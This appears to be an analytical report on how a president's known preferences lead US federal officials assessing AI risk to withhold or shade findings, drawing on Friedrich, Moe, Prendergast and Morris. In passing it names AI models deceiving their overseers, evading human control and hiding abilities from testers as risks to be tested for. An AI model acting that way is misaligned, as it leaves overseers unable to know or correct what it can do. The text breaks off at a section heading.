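# How a president's preferences shape government work on AI risk: self-restraint among officials and the credibility of their assessments

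## Who assesses AI risk in the US government, and what the president has said he wants

Most of the US federal officials who assess the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), or propose what to do about them, work directly or indirectly for the president. He chooses their chiefs, can dismiss most of those chiefs, and talks about AI in public often enough that officials can guess which conclusions would please him. Some officials hold back or alter their work because of how they expect him to react, without being told to. This report calls that behaviour self-restraint. It is hard to see from outside because there is no order to leak and often no document to request. But it matters to anyone who has to decide how much to trust a government statement that an AI system is dangerous or safe.

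### Assessments and proposals

A risk assessment is a judgment about what could happen and how likely it is, while a policy proposal is a recommendation about what to do. For example, "This AI model can break into a hospital's computers without expert help" is an assessment, or part of one, and "Its developer should show it to the government before releasing it" is a proposal.

Officials often have to put factual assessments and policy recommendations in one document. In October 2023 President Joe Biden gave the secretary of homeland security 180 days to study whether people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required the secretary to assess, in a single report, which types of model might pose such risks and to recommend how to regulate the way developers train, release and use them. The accuracy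 of the assessment didn't depend on what Biden wanted, but the recommendations depended on how much safety he wanted and how much he would ask industry to pay for it, which an elected president is entitled to decide.

Assessment and policy are not always easy to separate. On June 2, 2026, President Donald Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House order directing several departments to build a classified test of AI models' skill at cyber operations. A model that passes a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". (A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time.) Measuring a model's skill is assessment, but choosing the threshold is partly policy, because a low threshold catches more harmless models and a high one misses more dangerous ones. An official could move the threshold in the direction the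 president would like without falsifying anything.

### Career officials, appointees and advisers

Career officials do most of the testing and drafting. Agencies hire them through a merit system, they usually stay when the presidency changes hands, and the law limits the grounds for firing them. Political appointees run the agencies and the White House offices. The president picks them, the Senate confirms the most senior, and nearly all leave office when he does, or earlier if he loses confidence in them.

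Outside advisers keep their jobs at universities and companies and have no authority over any agency. Biden's order also involved outsiders, directing the secretary of defense to hire the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, a private scientific body, to study how AI could increase biological risks.

A career scientist can produce a result the president would rather not hear and keep the job. But the result normally reaches senior officials through a political appointee, who has less job protection and more to lose.

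### The bodies

The government's main center for testing frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory in the Commerce Department that also writes technical standards, most of which companies adopt by choice. The Biden administration founded the center as the AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, and by November 2026 was calling it CAISSI.

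The Executive Office of the President, the staff that serves the president directly, includes two small coordinating offices, both headed by appointees. The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) advises the president on science and coordinates it across the agencies. The Office of the National Cyber Director does similar work for the defense of American computer networks.

The National Security Agency (NSA) collects foreign communications and protects the government's secret ones. It is part of the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War. Under the June 2026 order, the NSA's director makes the final decision on which models count as covered, after consulting the national cyber director and the president's science adviser, among others. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), pointed out that Trump had given this decision to an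 intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The difference is large for outsiders, because NIST publishes much of its work and the NSA's benchmark will be classified.

The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) consists mostly of outside advisers, and a new president usually re-establishes it by executive order. It can write reports and make recommendations, but it doesn't test AI models or run an agency.

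The newest body is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on October 4, 2026. Its heads are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* also includes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, in the leadership team. All four are political appointees and report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

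### Testing is voluntary

Companies choose whether to let the federal government test a frontier model before release. In his June 2026 order, Trump asked officials to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. He added that nothing in that section of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

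By October 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had taken part in reviews of their top models managed by the Commerce Department, according to sources cited in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026).

Biden did use compulsion, but for a narrower purpose. He invoked the Defense Production Act, a law on industry and national defense, to make developers of the largest models report to the government. The requirement initially covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their developers had to hand over the results of red-team tests, in which people attack a system to find its flaws, but officials gained no right to test the models themselves.

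So a tester at CAISI depends on both the president, who can change the center's job, and the companies, which can stop sending models.

### What two presidents told their officials, 2023 to 2026

Biden opened his executive order of October 30, 2023 by writing that AI "holds extraordinary potential for both promise and peril", and he placed "the highest urgency" on governing it safely. He asked NIST for ways to evaluate AI, with a focus on capabilities that could cause harm. The dangers he named included biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that evade human control through deception. He also wanted AI's benefits, and devoted a good part of the order to innovation and competition. Still, an official in 2024 could easily conclude that the president wanted dangers found. That is also a source of pressure, because a tester who found little to worry about may have felt awkward reporting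 it.

Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office. It was one of 78 items on the list in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The list also included Biden's order on PCAST, and Trump created his own council three days later. The reasons Trump gave for the list as a whole concerned diversity programs, the border and climate policy, and none concerned AI. An official at the AI Safety Institute that evening knew that the president opposed the order that had shaped much of the institute's work, but could not know which parts of it he objected to.

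Three days later, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), Trump made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order required his advisers and the agency heads to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever was, or might be, inconsistent with the new policy. Agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind it, within the law. The phrase "might be" gave officials wide discretion. Trump didn't list the projects he objected to or use the words "risk" or "safety", so officials had to decide for themselves whether a test for, say, biological misuse was an obstacle to dominance or a support for national security, which he had also named as a goal.

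Vice President JD Vance was blunter a few weeks later in Paris. He said the future would be won "by building", not "by hand-wringing about safety", as Axios reported in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

The administration released its AI Action Plan, which Trump had requested in the January order, on July 23, 2025 (Skadden, *White House Releases AI Action Plan*, 2025). The plan described AI as a race for "global dominance" and aimed to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" (quoted in Klare, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, 2026). But it also gave CAISI the job of evaluating frontier models for national security risks. For career testers, this was probably the most useful signal of the year, because it showed which kind of danger the White House still wanted to hear about.

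Trump continued to describe Biden's approach as an attack on the industry. In December 2025, eleven months after item 59, he gave a reason for it in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025): "I revoked my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry".

### The turn towards testing

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic previewed a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The model could find very complicated software flaws and work out how to exploit them, and Anthropic said it had found thousands, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic did not release the model to the general public. The timing was awkward for the administration because the Pentagon had recently declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company tried to limit military uses of its models.

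Within weeks the White House was considering a formal government role in vetting new models before release. The Commerce Department announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A White House official told Axios that any policy announcement "will come directly from the president" and that talk of possible orders was speculation. Until Trump made such an announcement, officials faced a new danger under a standing policy that opposed the most obvious response to it.

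Trump postponed the signing of his AI executive order, planned for May, and the period of early access shrank from 90 days in earlier drafts to 30, as Washington Technology reported in *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). In the order he signed on June 2, he wrote that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", but he acknowledged in the next paragraph that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations that require coordinated action". On June 6 he issued a memorandum that required rigorous testing of the AI systems used in national security work.

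Klare took the June order, together with the memorandum, as a sign of a more cautious stance. Axios, in *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape*, concluded that AI safety was not the order's centerpiece, and noted that CAISI had no role in it and was not named. (The departments must consult NIST's director, among others.) Both readings fit the text. The testing that Trump ordered on June 2 covers only cyber capabilities. It omits biological weapons and loss of human control, which Biden had listed beside cyberattacks. An official could now cite a presidential order to justify studying how models help hackers, but not to justify studying whether models deceive their overseers.

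Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Axios that policy was hard to predict because the administration would change its approach quickly if the president's views shifted again. This also means that an assessment the president would welcome in June might annoy him in September.

### Trump's rejection of a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. The next day, reporters asked Trump about slowing down while he was at his golf resort in Ireland. He said "we can put guardrails", according to ABC News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), but he blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" and said "they're bringing up things that won't happen". He said he wanted to keep the American lead over China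 "because whoever wins AI wins".

Most of what Trump had said about AI until then concerned what the government should do, but "things that won't happen" is a claim about the world. A loyal official can accept a president's "I don't want a slowdown" as the rejection of a proposal and keep measuring. But when the president says the feared events won't occur, he has made his own risk assessment, and an official whose tests suggest otherwise now has an adverse finding, a result that conflicts with what the president is known or thought to want. Officials heard the remark, though one shouldn't read too much into it, since Trump gave it as an offhand answer between golf shots and didn't specify which events he meant.

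On September 29, technology executives signed an AI accord with the White House, and Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

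### The task force

Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force. In a post quoted in ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026), he wrote that its job is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", and to protect Americans' interests and improve their lives. Ruberry reported that the group has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the federal government is responsible for. The assignment again combines assessment and proposal in one document, as Biden's request to the secretary of homeland security did, but this time a committee of appointees is in charge of both.

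The committee's members disagree. Curi reported that Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, also a member, have worked behind the scenes for some oversight. Michael and David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, are wary of anything that might slow development or protect the biggest companies from competition. A lower-level official who wants to know the White House's view could therefore get two different answers, depending on whom they ask.

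"There is no daylight between the president and anyone else," Kupor told Curi, adding that "we need to win". He said Trump had explicitly told the task force that nothing may become a bottleneck for innovation and that America has to stay ahead while it finds a safe path. The task force had those instructions within two days of its announcement, when it still had nearly all of its 120 days to study the risks.

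## Four ways a leader's preferences reach officials' work

According to Kupor, Trump told the task force directly what he wanted. Most officials never hear from the president themselves and work from speeches, orders, remarks to reporters and whatever their own chiefs pass down. A report can fail to appear for quite different reasons.

In a hypothetical case, a federal testing team finds in March that a popular AI model can guide a beginner through breaking into a water company's control system. The president has said that such fears are exaggerated. By September the team has published nothing. The president's view could have led to this in four ways.

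One way is *direction*, an explicit instruction from a superior to do, change or stop something. For example, an under secretary phones the head of the team in April and tells her not to publish. The instruction can be spoken or written, but one person has to give it and another has to receive it.

In another case, the team sends the report to the White House for review, as it does with everything, and the reviewers never send it back. *Clearance* is the standing rule that agencies must submit proposals, testimony and reports for approval before releasing them. Rudalevige (2023) traces central clearance to the 1930s for draft laws and executive orders, and to the early 1980s for significant regulations. A reviewer who tells the team to cut a page is also giving a direction, so clearance and direction often occur together.

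Or perhaps the president has put someone in charge who has argued for years that laboratory hacking tests reveal little about real attacks. She reads the report, thinks it weak and puts it aside, as she would have under any president. This is *selection*, in which a leader chooses officials who already share the leader's views and so need no pressure to agree.

In the last account, the head of the team thinks the findings are right, and nobody has told her to withhold them. She doesn't send the report because she expects the president to be angry and fears for her job or her team's budget. This is *self-restraint*, an official's decision to hold back or alter work, without being told to, because of how they expect the leader to react.

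All four accounts apply equally to the reverse case, in which a report finds little danger but the president has based his policy on the danger.

### Agreement and loyalty

Political scientists usually discuss selection under the broader name of politicization, a term they use in different ways. Hugh Heclo distinguished four senses, which Lewis (2005) lists in *Staffing Alone*: putting political appointees above career staff or into their posts, choosing appointees only for their loyalty, drawing civil servants into political fights, and promoting people for their political attitudes. Lewis studied the number of appointees in the Executive Office of the President between 1988 and 2004. He found some preliminary evidence that presidents add more appointees to agencies whose views differ from their own. He argues that this reduces competence, because career staff hold much of an agency's expertise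 and institutional memory.

On the Statecraft podcast episode *The Strongman Presidency*, Terry Moe defined politicization more loosely, as hiring "loyalists, or people who think like you do", and said that this alone gets a president a lot of compliance. His 1985 essay on the "politicized presidency" is the best-known account of why presidents politicize.

Moe's definition covers both appointees who think like the president and appointees who are loyal to the president, and a report may go missing for different reasons under each. Someone who thinks like the president shelves the water report because she finds it unconvincing. A loyalist may shelve it even though she finds it convincing, which is self-restraint even though the president picked her. Some appointees are neither. Lewis (2009) argues in *Revisiting the Administrative Presidency* that presidents often hand out posts as patronage,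 and that this can make the bureaucracy harder for them to control. So an outsider can't conclude that an appointee agrees with the president about AI just because she runs an office.

### Friedrich's rule of anticipated reactions

Political scientists have long known that people can change what they do because they expect a certain reaction, even when no one has given an order. The standard statement comes from Carl Friedrich's *Constitutional Government and Politics* (1937). Friedrich was trying to explain why influence is much harder to observe than open command. He wrote that most influence changes what people do "without any outward appearance of change", because the people under the influence work out in advance how the other side will react.

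Friedrich's example was the British Foreign Office. Someone asked Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior permanent official there, how much public opinion affected British foreign policy. Crowe could think of only one case, a dispute over Venezuela, in which it had forced the office to change course, implying that the public had very little influence. Friedrich thought Crowe had forgotten that officials discussed nearly every day how the public and Parliament would react to their decisions. They rarely had to reverse a policy because they had already avoided the ones that would have got them into trouble.

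Friedrich's second case had graver consequences. Before the First World War, the foreign secretary, Lord Grey, hesitated to make clear whether Britain would fight beside France and Russia, because he believed the cabinet would have to resign if it announced that Britain would. Crowe bitterly opposed the hesitation. Friedrich thought Crowe was right about the policy but that Grey had judged the cabinet's position correctly. He called the episode influence "of the most fatal sort", although the Liberal public had not actually vetoed anything.

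From this he drew the rule that when we can see a decision reversed and trace the reversal to some person or group, their influence probably runs through the whole setting, including the many decisions that nobody reversed. His reasoning, reconstructed in slightly different terms, is that officials avoid reversals by correctly guessing what will be accepted. A visible reversal means that someone guessed wrong, and everyone who sees it learns to guess more carefully.

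Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order was a very visible reversal. Friedrich's rule suggests that officials who work on AI also adjusted much other work that Trump never touched. That is a reason to look for such adjustments, but it can't show that any particular report went missing because of them. The rule is also rather too broad, because new presidents routinely undo what their predecessors did, and it would lead us to suspect hidden influence in almost every administration.

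### The same empty space

In September, an outsider looking for the water report sees the same thing in all four accounts, but each leaves different evidence. Two people remember a phone call, and one of them may talk. A report stuck in clearance has a submission date and a reviewer. An appointee who agrees with the president has probably said so in speeches and articles. Self-restraint leaves at most an unpublished draft, which many innocent delays also leave. If the head of the team saw trouble coming early enough, she never ran the test, so there is no draft.

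A reporter who requests every instruction about the report will get nothing back. That result is consistent with self-restraint, but also with an unwritten instruction, a team that fell behind, or a report that wasn't very good.

The opposite danger is to treat silence as proof. Moe's co-author, William Howell, and the host of Statecraft disagreed about one such silence. The host said that in the summer of 2025, people in Washington expected the administration to ask the Supreme Court for more power to withhold money that Congress had appropriated. The administration never brought the case. The host suspected that it expected to lose, which would make the missing case a sign of the court's hidden strength. Howell saw that the president was cutting those funds anyway and the court was not stopping him, which would make it a sign of the court's weakness. The absence of a case could not show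 which of them was right.

### Five tests

One needs facts from around the silence. Five questions help to find them:

1. Did anyone give an instruction?
2. Did the silence come before it?
3. Did the official privately hold another view?
4. Did behaviour change when the leader, or the leader's position, changed?
5. Is an ordinary explanation enough?

An official who stops work after being instructed to is normally following direction rather than restraining herself, so the dates matter. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and three days later gave an instruction to review the work done under it. An official who quietly dropped a project on January 21, before the instruction, was acting on a guess, while one who dropped it in February could point to the instruction, vague as it was. Some cases involve both. If the text plainly required an official to suspend one project and she suspended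 three, she was following direction on one and restraining herself on the other two.

Telling self-restraint from selection requires knowing what the official privately thought. Good evidence would be a draft, an email or a remark to a colleague from before the official went silent. What officials say after they leave is weaker evidence. Richard Clarke, a career counterterrorism expert, stayed on the National Security Council staff in 2001 because of his expertise, and publicly criticized the administration's handling of terrorism after he left. Lewis uses him to show that holdovers can have views very different from the president's. But a former official who speaks out may have changed her mind since, or may have been saying the same thing inside the government, in which case she didn't restrain herself.

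A change of president is a rough natural experiment. If a team published alarming results under one president and withheld similar results under the next, the change of leader probably contributed. But a new president also brings new appointees, instructions and reviewers, so the comparison can't show which of them caused the difference. The causes are easier to separate when a president changes his own mind, because much of the staff stays in place. Trump did so in the spring of 2026, when he turned towards testing. If a team had held back findings about hacking until then and released them soon after, without anyone asking for them, that would be hard to explain by selection.

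Reports are often missing for ordinary reasons. The test may have been badly designed, or the company may need another month to fix the flaw before anyone describes it publicly. The details may be classified, or the team may have too few people for its workload. A reader can check these explanations by comparing the missing report with ones the president would have liked. If the same team released a reassuring report in six weeks, with the same small sample and the same secrecy problems, sample size and secrecy do little to explain why the other report is missing.

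Few cases will provide answers to all five questions. The strongest evidence one can expect is roughly that an official kept a clearly dated draft, told a colleague that it was right, heard from nobody about it, and published it after the president changed his position. With only two or three of the answers, one can usually conclude only that a case is "consistent with self-restraint".

### Hard cases

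*The official who agrees.* If the head of the team really does think the water report is weak, it would be unfair to say she is restraining herself. This doesn't help the water company much. The president's preference still indirectly explains why nobody has read the report, since he chose someone who would find it weak. Or she may have come to agree with him after she took the job. Whether pressure can change what officials believe, as well as what they publish, is a separate and harder problem.

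*The official who misreads the leader.* Suppose that in the spring of 2025 a tester heard Vance's line about "hand-wringing" and dropped a study of how AI might help an attacker. The action plan in July would have shown that the White House wanted such work. Dropping the study would still be self-restraint, because the definition depends on what the official expects. The president doesn't have to want the silence or know about it. Misreadings like this also confuse anyone who looks for changes in behaviour when the leader's position changes, because officials respond to the position they believe he holds.

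*An official may delay a report to save it.* She expects an outburst if the report comes out in April, so she holds it until September, when the budget has passed and the president is busy. This counts as self-restraint under the definition, even though she wants the finding to come out. But anyone who has buried a report can claim the same purpose. Her claim is more believable if she set a release date, told someone about it, and released the text unchanged. Even an honest delay leaves the water company exposed for five months.

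*The official who gets a hint.* An under secretary phones the head of a team and asks whether this is really the moment to release its report. This isn't direction, because he gave no explicit instruction. She has to work out what he means, and if she holds the report back, she is acting on an expectation, though one he deliberately created. Hints appeal to superiors because both people can later say truthfully that nobody ordered anything.

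Trump's instruction to the task force about bottlenecks raises a similar difficulty. It is plainly about policy and doesn't require members to find that the risks are small, but a member who lowers a risk estimate because of it may feel that she was only doing as she was told.

### Why deference may be proper

So far self-restraint may sound like simple cowardice. There is a serious argument that much of it is what officials ought to do:

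1. Voters choose the president, and can throw him or his party out.
2. Nobody votes for the officials who test AI models or draft rules for them.
3. When the president and an official disagree about what the government should do, an official who goes her own way overrules the voters.
4. So officials should follow the president's priorities.
5. A president can't issue an order about everything. An official who knows his priorities should therefore apply them without waiting to be told.

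The last step is a defense of self-restraint, and it has some merit, because any large organization would stop functioning if people did nothing until they had explicit orders. In 1967 the Bureau of the Budget, now the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), studied its own failure to satisfy President Lyndon Johnson. As Pfiffner recounts in *OMB*, staff complained in one paper that the bureau had almost nobody with political sensitivity, people "who read the signals". The staff were mostly career professionals, and they regarded their inability to guess what the president wanted as a defect.

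Friedrich's British examples also support the argument. The officials he described anticipated how Parliament and the public would react. Most people would call that accountability, and would be alarmed if a foreign ministry never did it.

Moe wrote in 1985 that presidents demand so much responsiveness because voters expect far more from them than the office equips them to deliver. In his account, presidents of both parties respond by pulling decisions into the White House and filling agencies with their own people. He attributed this to the institutions, not to the character of particular presidents. Politicians also doubt that career officials are neutral. The political scientist Francis Rourke described a climate in which people suspect bureaucrats of bias, or even of trying to sabotage policies they dislike. If a tester privately favours strict regulation of AI, her idea of what is alarming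 may deserve a little suspicion.

Moe offered this as an explanation rather than an endorsement, and four decades later he told Statecraft that presidential power had grown so much that in the wrong hands it could bring down democracy.

The argument's opening premise is also less secure than it looks, because American voters elect Congress too. The critical essay *Bureaucracy and Constitutionalism* attributes an older version of the argument, with Congress in the president's place, to the political scientist Charles Hyneman. In that version, the legislature should be supreme over the bureaucrats because the people should get what they want and the legislature's wishes are the best approximation of that. Congress writes agencies' missions into law, as Howell pointed out in the podcast. If a statute requires a report on some AI risk, an official who withholds it to please the president is defying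 Congress, which voters also elected.

### Findings and decisions

The best reply is that nearly all of the argument is right, but its scope is too broad. Winning an election gives a president the right to decide what the government should do, but no special knowledge of whether a model can help a beginner break into a water company. The disagreement in step 3 is about what to do, and the head of the team can fully follow the president's policy while telling him that her test came out badly.

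American public administration has long called this combination neutral competence. Heclo, as quoted by the Cato Institute, defined it as giving "cooperation and best independent judgment of the issues to partisan bosses" while being uncommitted enough to do the same for the next ones. Officials owe both, so one who cooperates but keeps her judgment to herself is doing half the job. According to Elmer Staats, a former official, President Harry Truman put it more simply: "Give me your best professional analysis, I'll make the political judgement."

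Career staff seem to believe in this arrangement. For *Threats to Administrative Competence*, Shapiro interviewed people at OMB, a research service in the Department of Agriculture and two congressional offices. Almost all of them thought they owed political leaders the best information, whether or not the leaders wanted to hear it, and felt strongly that policy decisions weren't theirs to make. These interviews are good evidence that staff hold this norm but much weaker evidence that they follow it, because people who endorse it in an interview may still hesitate to report an unwelcome finding.

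The arrangement also serves presidents, because a president known for manipulated numbers has trouble using honest ones. Pfiffner describes how President Richard Nixon put political appointees directly over OMB's career examiners, so that political judgment entered the analysis before it reached senior officials. OMB later defended several presidents' budgets with optimistic economic assumptions that repeatedly proved wrong. The nonpartisan Congressional Budget Office was consistently more accurate, and OMB lost credibility with Congress.

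The reply has limits, and they favour the president more than testers might like. Choosing what to study is itself a decision, so if he would rather spend money on tests of hacking than on tests of whether models deceive their overseers, officials should run the tests he wants, even though nobody will then learn much about deception. Publication is a harder case, because the duty to give leaders one's best judgment requires the head of the team to tell her superiors what she found but doesn't obviously entitle her to tell everyone else.

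The argument for deference rests on voters' power to judge the president, and they can't judge how he handled a danger if his officials kept it from them. Neutral competence also serves later presidents. Miller Center's *The instruments with which to work* describes the mid-century budget bureau as serving the office of the presidency as well as the man who held it. If nobody writes down a finding in 2026, whoever takes office in 2029 won't have it. Both points allow secrecy that protects people, such as withholding the details of an attack until the company has fixed the flaw.

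Self-restraint also weakens accountability in a way that direction doesn't. When the under secretary orders the head of the team to hold back the report, an appointee has made the choice, and Congress or the voters can hold him and the president responsible for it. When she holds it back on her own guess about what the president wants, an unelected official has decided in the president's name, which the argument for deference was meant to prevent. The president may not even know that the report exists. He can ask later for a proposal that she wrongly held back, but he can't ask for a finding that he has never heard of.

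## Why an official would hold back

In the water company case, the head of the testing team believes her findings and nobody has told her to suppress them, yet she leaves the report in a drawer. She could have several reasons, some of them respectable.

### Five motives

The most obvious reason for an official to hold back is to keep her job. Even if nobody can easily fire her, a superior can move her to duller work or pass her over for promotion. Political appointees have more to fear. They held only about 0.24% of federal posts between 1997 and 2019, according to *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, 2023), but her report has to get past one of them.

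An official can also lose her access to the leader while keeping her job. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was once "on the outs", partly for going off message in television interviews, according to sources cited in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. After he imposed export controls on Anthropic, he was leading meetings on the sidelines of the G7 summit and standing beside Trump at a press conference. "He's fixing a problem. He's not being a problem," a senior official told Axios. An adviser who has watched this may hold back on a matter as small as a water company to keep her influence with the president for a bigger one.

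An official may also hold back to protect the agency's budget and remit. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Some people quoted there argue that bringing the center closer to Trump could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. A director who agrees with them might drop one alarming report to protect the center's ability to produce later ones, and she might be right that this isn't selfish.

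An official at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) may also hold back because the president might publicly contradict her team. Companies give CAISI access to their models voluntarily, and they would have less reason to cooperate if the team published a warning about a risk and the president told reporters the next day that it wouldn't happen.

Finally, the official may accept the argument for deference and sincerely think it her duty to stay quiet. But a sense of duty can just as easily make her speak, because she may feel she owes the truth to the president or to the people who drink the water.

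### When speaking is worth the risk

A simple rule shows how these motives add up. Suppose the head of the team gains *b* if she speaks and the president proves receptive, and loses *c* if he doesn't. She thinks he will be receptive with probability *p*. Staying silent gains and costs her nothing. On average, speaking is then worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* to her, and this is above zero only if

*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*).

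If *b* is 1 and *c* is 4, she shares the report only if she is more than 80% sure of a good reception. At 70%, she withholds it even though she thinks the president will probably welcome it.

The harsher the punishment, the surer she needs to be. With *c* at 9 she needs to be more than 90% sure, and with *c* at 19 more than 95%. Seeing somebody else punished more severely than the official expected is enough to have this effect, even if the leader punishes nobody new.

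A president can silence officials by becoming less predictable, even if he becomes no more hostile. Suppose an official sends him a report only when she thinks there is at least an 80% chance he will welcome it. She has two reports, one on hacking and one on AI models that deceive their overseers. At first his preferences are clear. She puts the chance at 95% for the hacking report and 5% for the other, so she sends only the hacking report. Then he starts changing his mind every few weeks, and she can only guess 50% for each. His average openness to the two reports is still 50%, but she now sends him neither.

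This result depends on the loss being larger than the gain. If *c* were half of *b*, the bar would be 33% and the unpredictable president would receive both reports. But the loss is probably larger for a tester, because she bears the punishment while most of the benefit of a published warning goes to the water company and its customers.

The rule is too simple because it assumes she loses nothing by staying silent. If attackers shut off the water next year, a reporter might find her draft. She may also sleep badly over having said nothing. If she loses *s* by staying silent, the bar falls to (*c* − *s*)/(*b* + *c*). With *s* at 2, it falls from 80% to 40%. A strong sense of duty to the public can make *s* larger than *c*, and then she speaks whatever she expects the president to do.

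A finding also usually has to pass through several people. If each of four officials has a 90% chance of passing it on, independently of the others, it gets through only about 66% of the time.

### Why subordinates agree with the boss

An official who doesn't want to bury a finding can shade it instead, which means altering its content or stated confidence to suit the recipient. For example, she can write "might" for "can", or 40% for 60%. Economists have studied why this happens even in organizations where the boss wants to know the answer.

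The classic paper is by Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*. The economist Robin Hanson sets out the basic model in a short essay, *Why Yes Men*, and it goes roughly like this:

1. A boss needs to estimate some number, such as the chance that an AI model can guide a beginner through an attack.
2. An employee can investigate. The harder she works, the more accurate her estimate, but the boss can't see how hard she works.
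3. The boss has a rougher estimate of his own.
4. Nobody will learn the true number in time to judge her by it.
5. So he rewards her according to how close her estimate comes to his.

Step 5 is a sensible way to get the employee to work, even though it sounds vain. She and her boss are estimating the same number, so an employee who investigates carefully will usually get closer to the boss's figure than one who makes something up.

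The problem arises when the official can also find out what her boss thinks. Suppose her tests point to 60%, and she has heard that he believes about 20%. Because she is rewarded for matching his view, she might report 40%. He can't tell whether her tests pointed to 40% or she adjusted a higher result towards his view, and part of what he receives is his own opinion presented as a laboratory finding. If she knew his figure exactly, she would do best to report 20% and could skip the tests. This can happen even if neither of them is dishonest by temperament and he never asked for agreement.

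Hanson thinks the model misses something about real yes-men. A boss in Prendergast's model ought to hide his opinion until the estimates are in, but most bosses of yes-men make their views clear. One explanation he offers is that their own bosses will judge them by whether their staff agree with them. That fits a government department well, since the under secretary answers to people in the White House. A president, by contrast, can't easily hide his views on AI because he has to campaign on them.

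Prendergast argues that firms may do better to drop incentive pay altogether so that their workers stay honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. They may be right in theory, but the civil service looks much more like Prendergast's solution. Fixed pay grades and limits on firing give an official less to gain by agreeing with her superior, but also less reason to work hard.

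Step 4 matters a good deal for AI. Other laboratories can often repeat a hacking test, so a tester who distorts the result may be caught. But few people can check an estimate of the chance that humans will lose control of AI systems in the next ten years, so we should expect officials to agree with their boss most on estimates like this.

### The honest adviser who fears looking biased

The employee in Prendergast's model wants the reward, but Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) shows that even an adviser who wants only good decisions may lie. One of its examples is a Cold War analyst who favours better relations with Cuba but doesn't want to seem soft on communism.

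His model can be applied to AI testing, with illustrative numbers. A president must decide how tightly to control a new AI model, which he initially thinks is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. A tester has evidence that is right three times out of four, but he sees only her report of it. He thinks there is an 80% chance that she wants what he wants, which is a level of control that fits the danger, and a 20% chance that she is a zealot who wants the tightest control whatever the evidence. Afterwards he learns whether the AI model was dangerous, and then asks her about another one.

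Morris solves the game backward, starting with the last question. At that point the tester has no reputation left to protect, so an honest one tells the truth and a zealot says "dangerous" whatever she finds. The president therefore takes "safe" at face value and discounts "dangerous". If he is certain that the tester is honest, her warning raises the probability he gives to danger from 50% to 75%. If he thinks there is an 80% chance that she is honest, it rises to 67%, and if he thinks the chance is 50%, it rises only to 58%. An honest tester therefore needs his trust if she wants her later warnings to count.

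Suppose for now that honest testers report what they find and zealots always warn of danger, and that the president is initially 80% sure a tester is honest. If she says a model is safe, his trust rises to 100%, because a zealot would never say so. If she says it is dangerous, his trust falls to 50% if she is wrong and to 75% if she is right. It falls even after a correct warning because zealots warn about every dangerous model, while honest testers warn about only three in four.

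So an honest tester who has found a real danger has a reason to call the model safe, to have more influence next time. The president can work this out, so he learns less from "safe" than he otherwise would. Morris proves that if later decisions matter enough compared with the present one, the adviser's words carry no information.

An official's concern for her reputation is sure to make her advice worthless only when the question at hand is relatively minor, so she would probably still report a catastrophe in the making. But the first sign of a serious problem is often a minor, ambiguous result, which she might not report.

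The model applies equally in reverse. If a president takes AI danger very seriously and suspects some advisers of being too friendly to industry, it is safer for officials to call a system dangerous, and an honest tester who finds nothing wrong is worse off for reporting it.

The president has reason to be suspicious, because some officials are zealots. His suspicion may lead them to moderate their advice, and it helps him identify them. Morris counts both as benefits, which may or may not outweigh the honest advice the president loses.

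His result also requires that the adviser can't prove what she saw. She can safely hand over a recording of an AI model breaking into a test network, because the recording is proof of what happened. Her judgment that the next version may learn to hide its abilities from testers is much harder to prove, and a suspicious listener can easily attribute it to her politics.

### What studies of federal employees found

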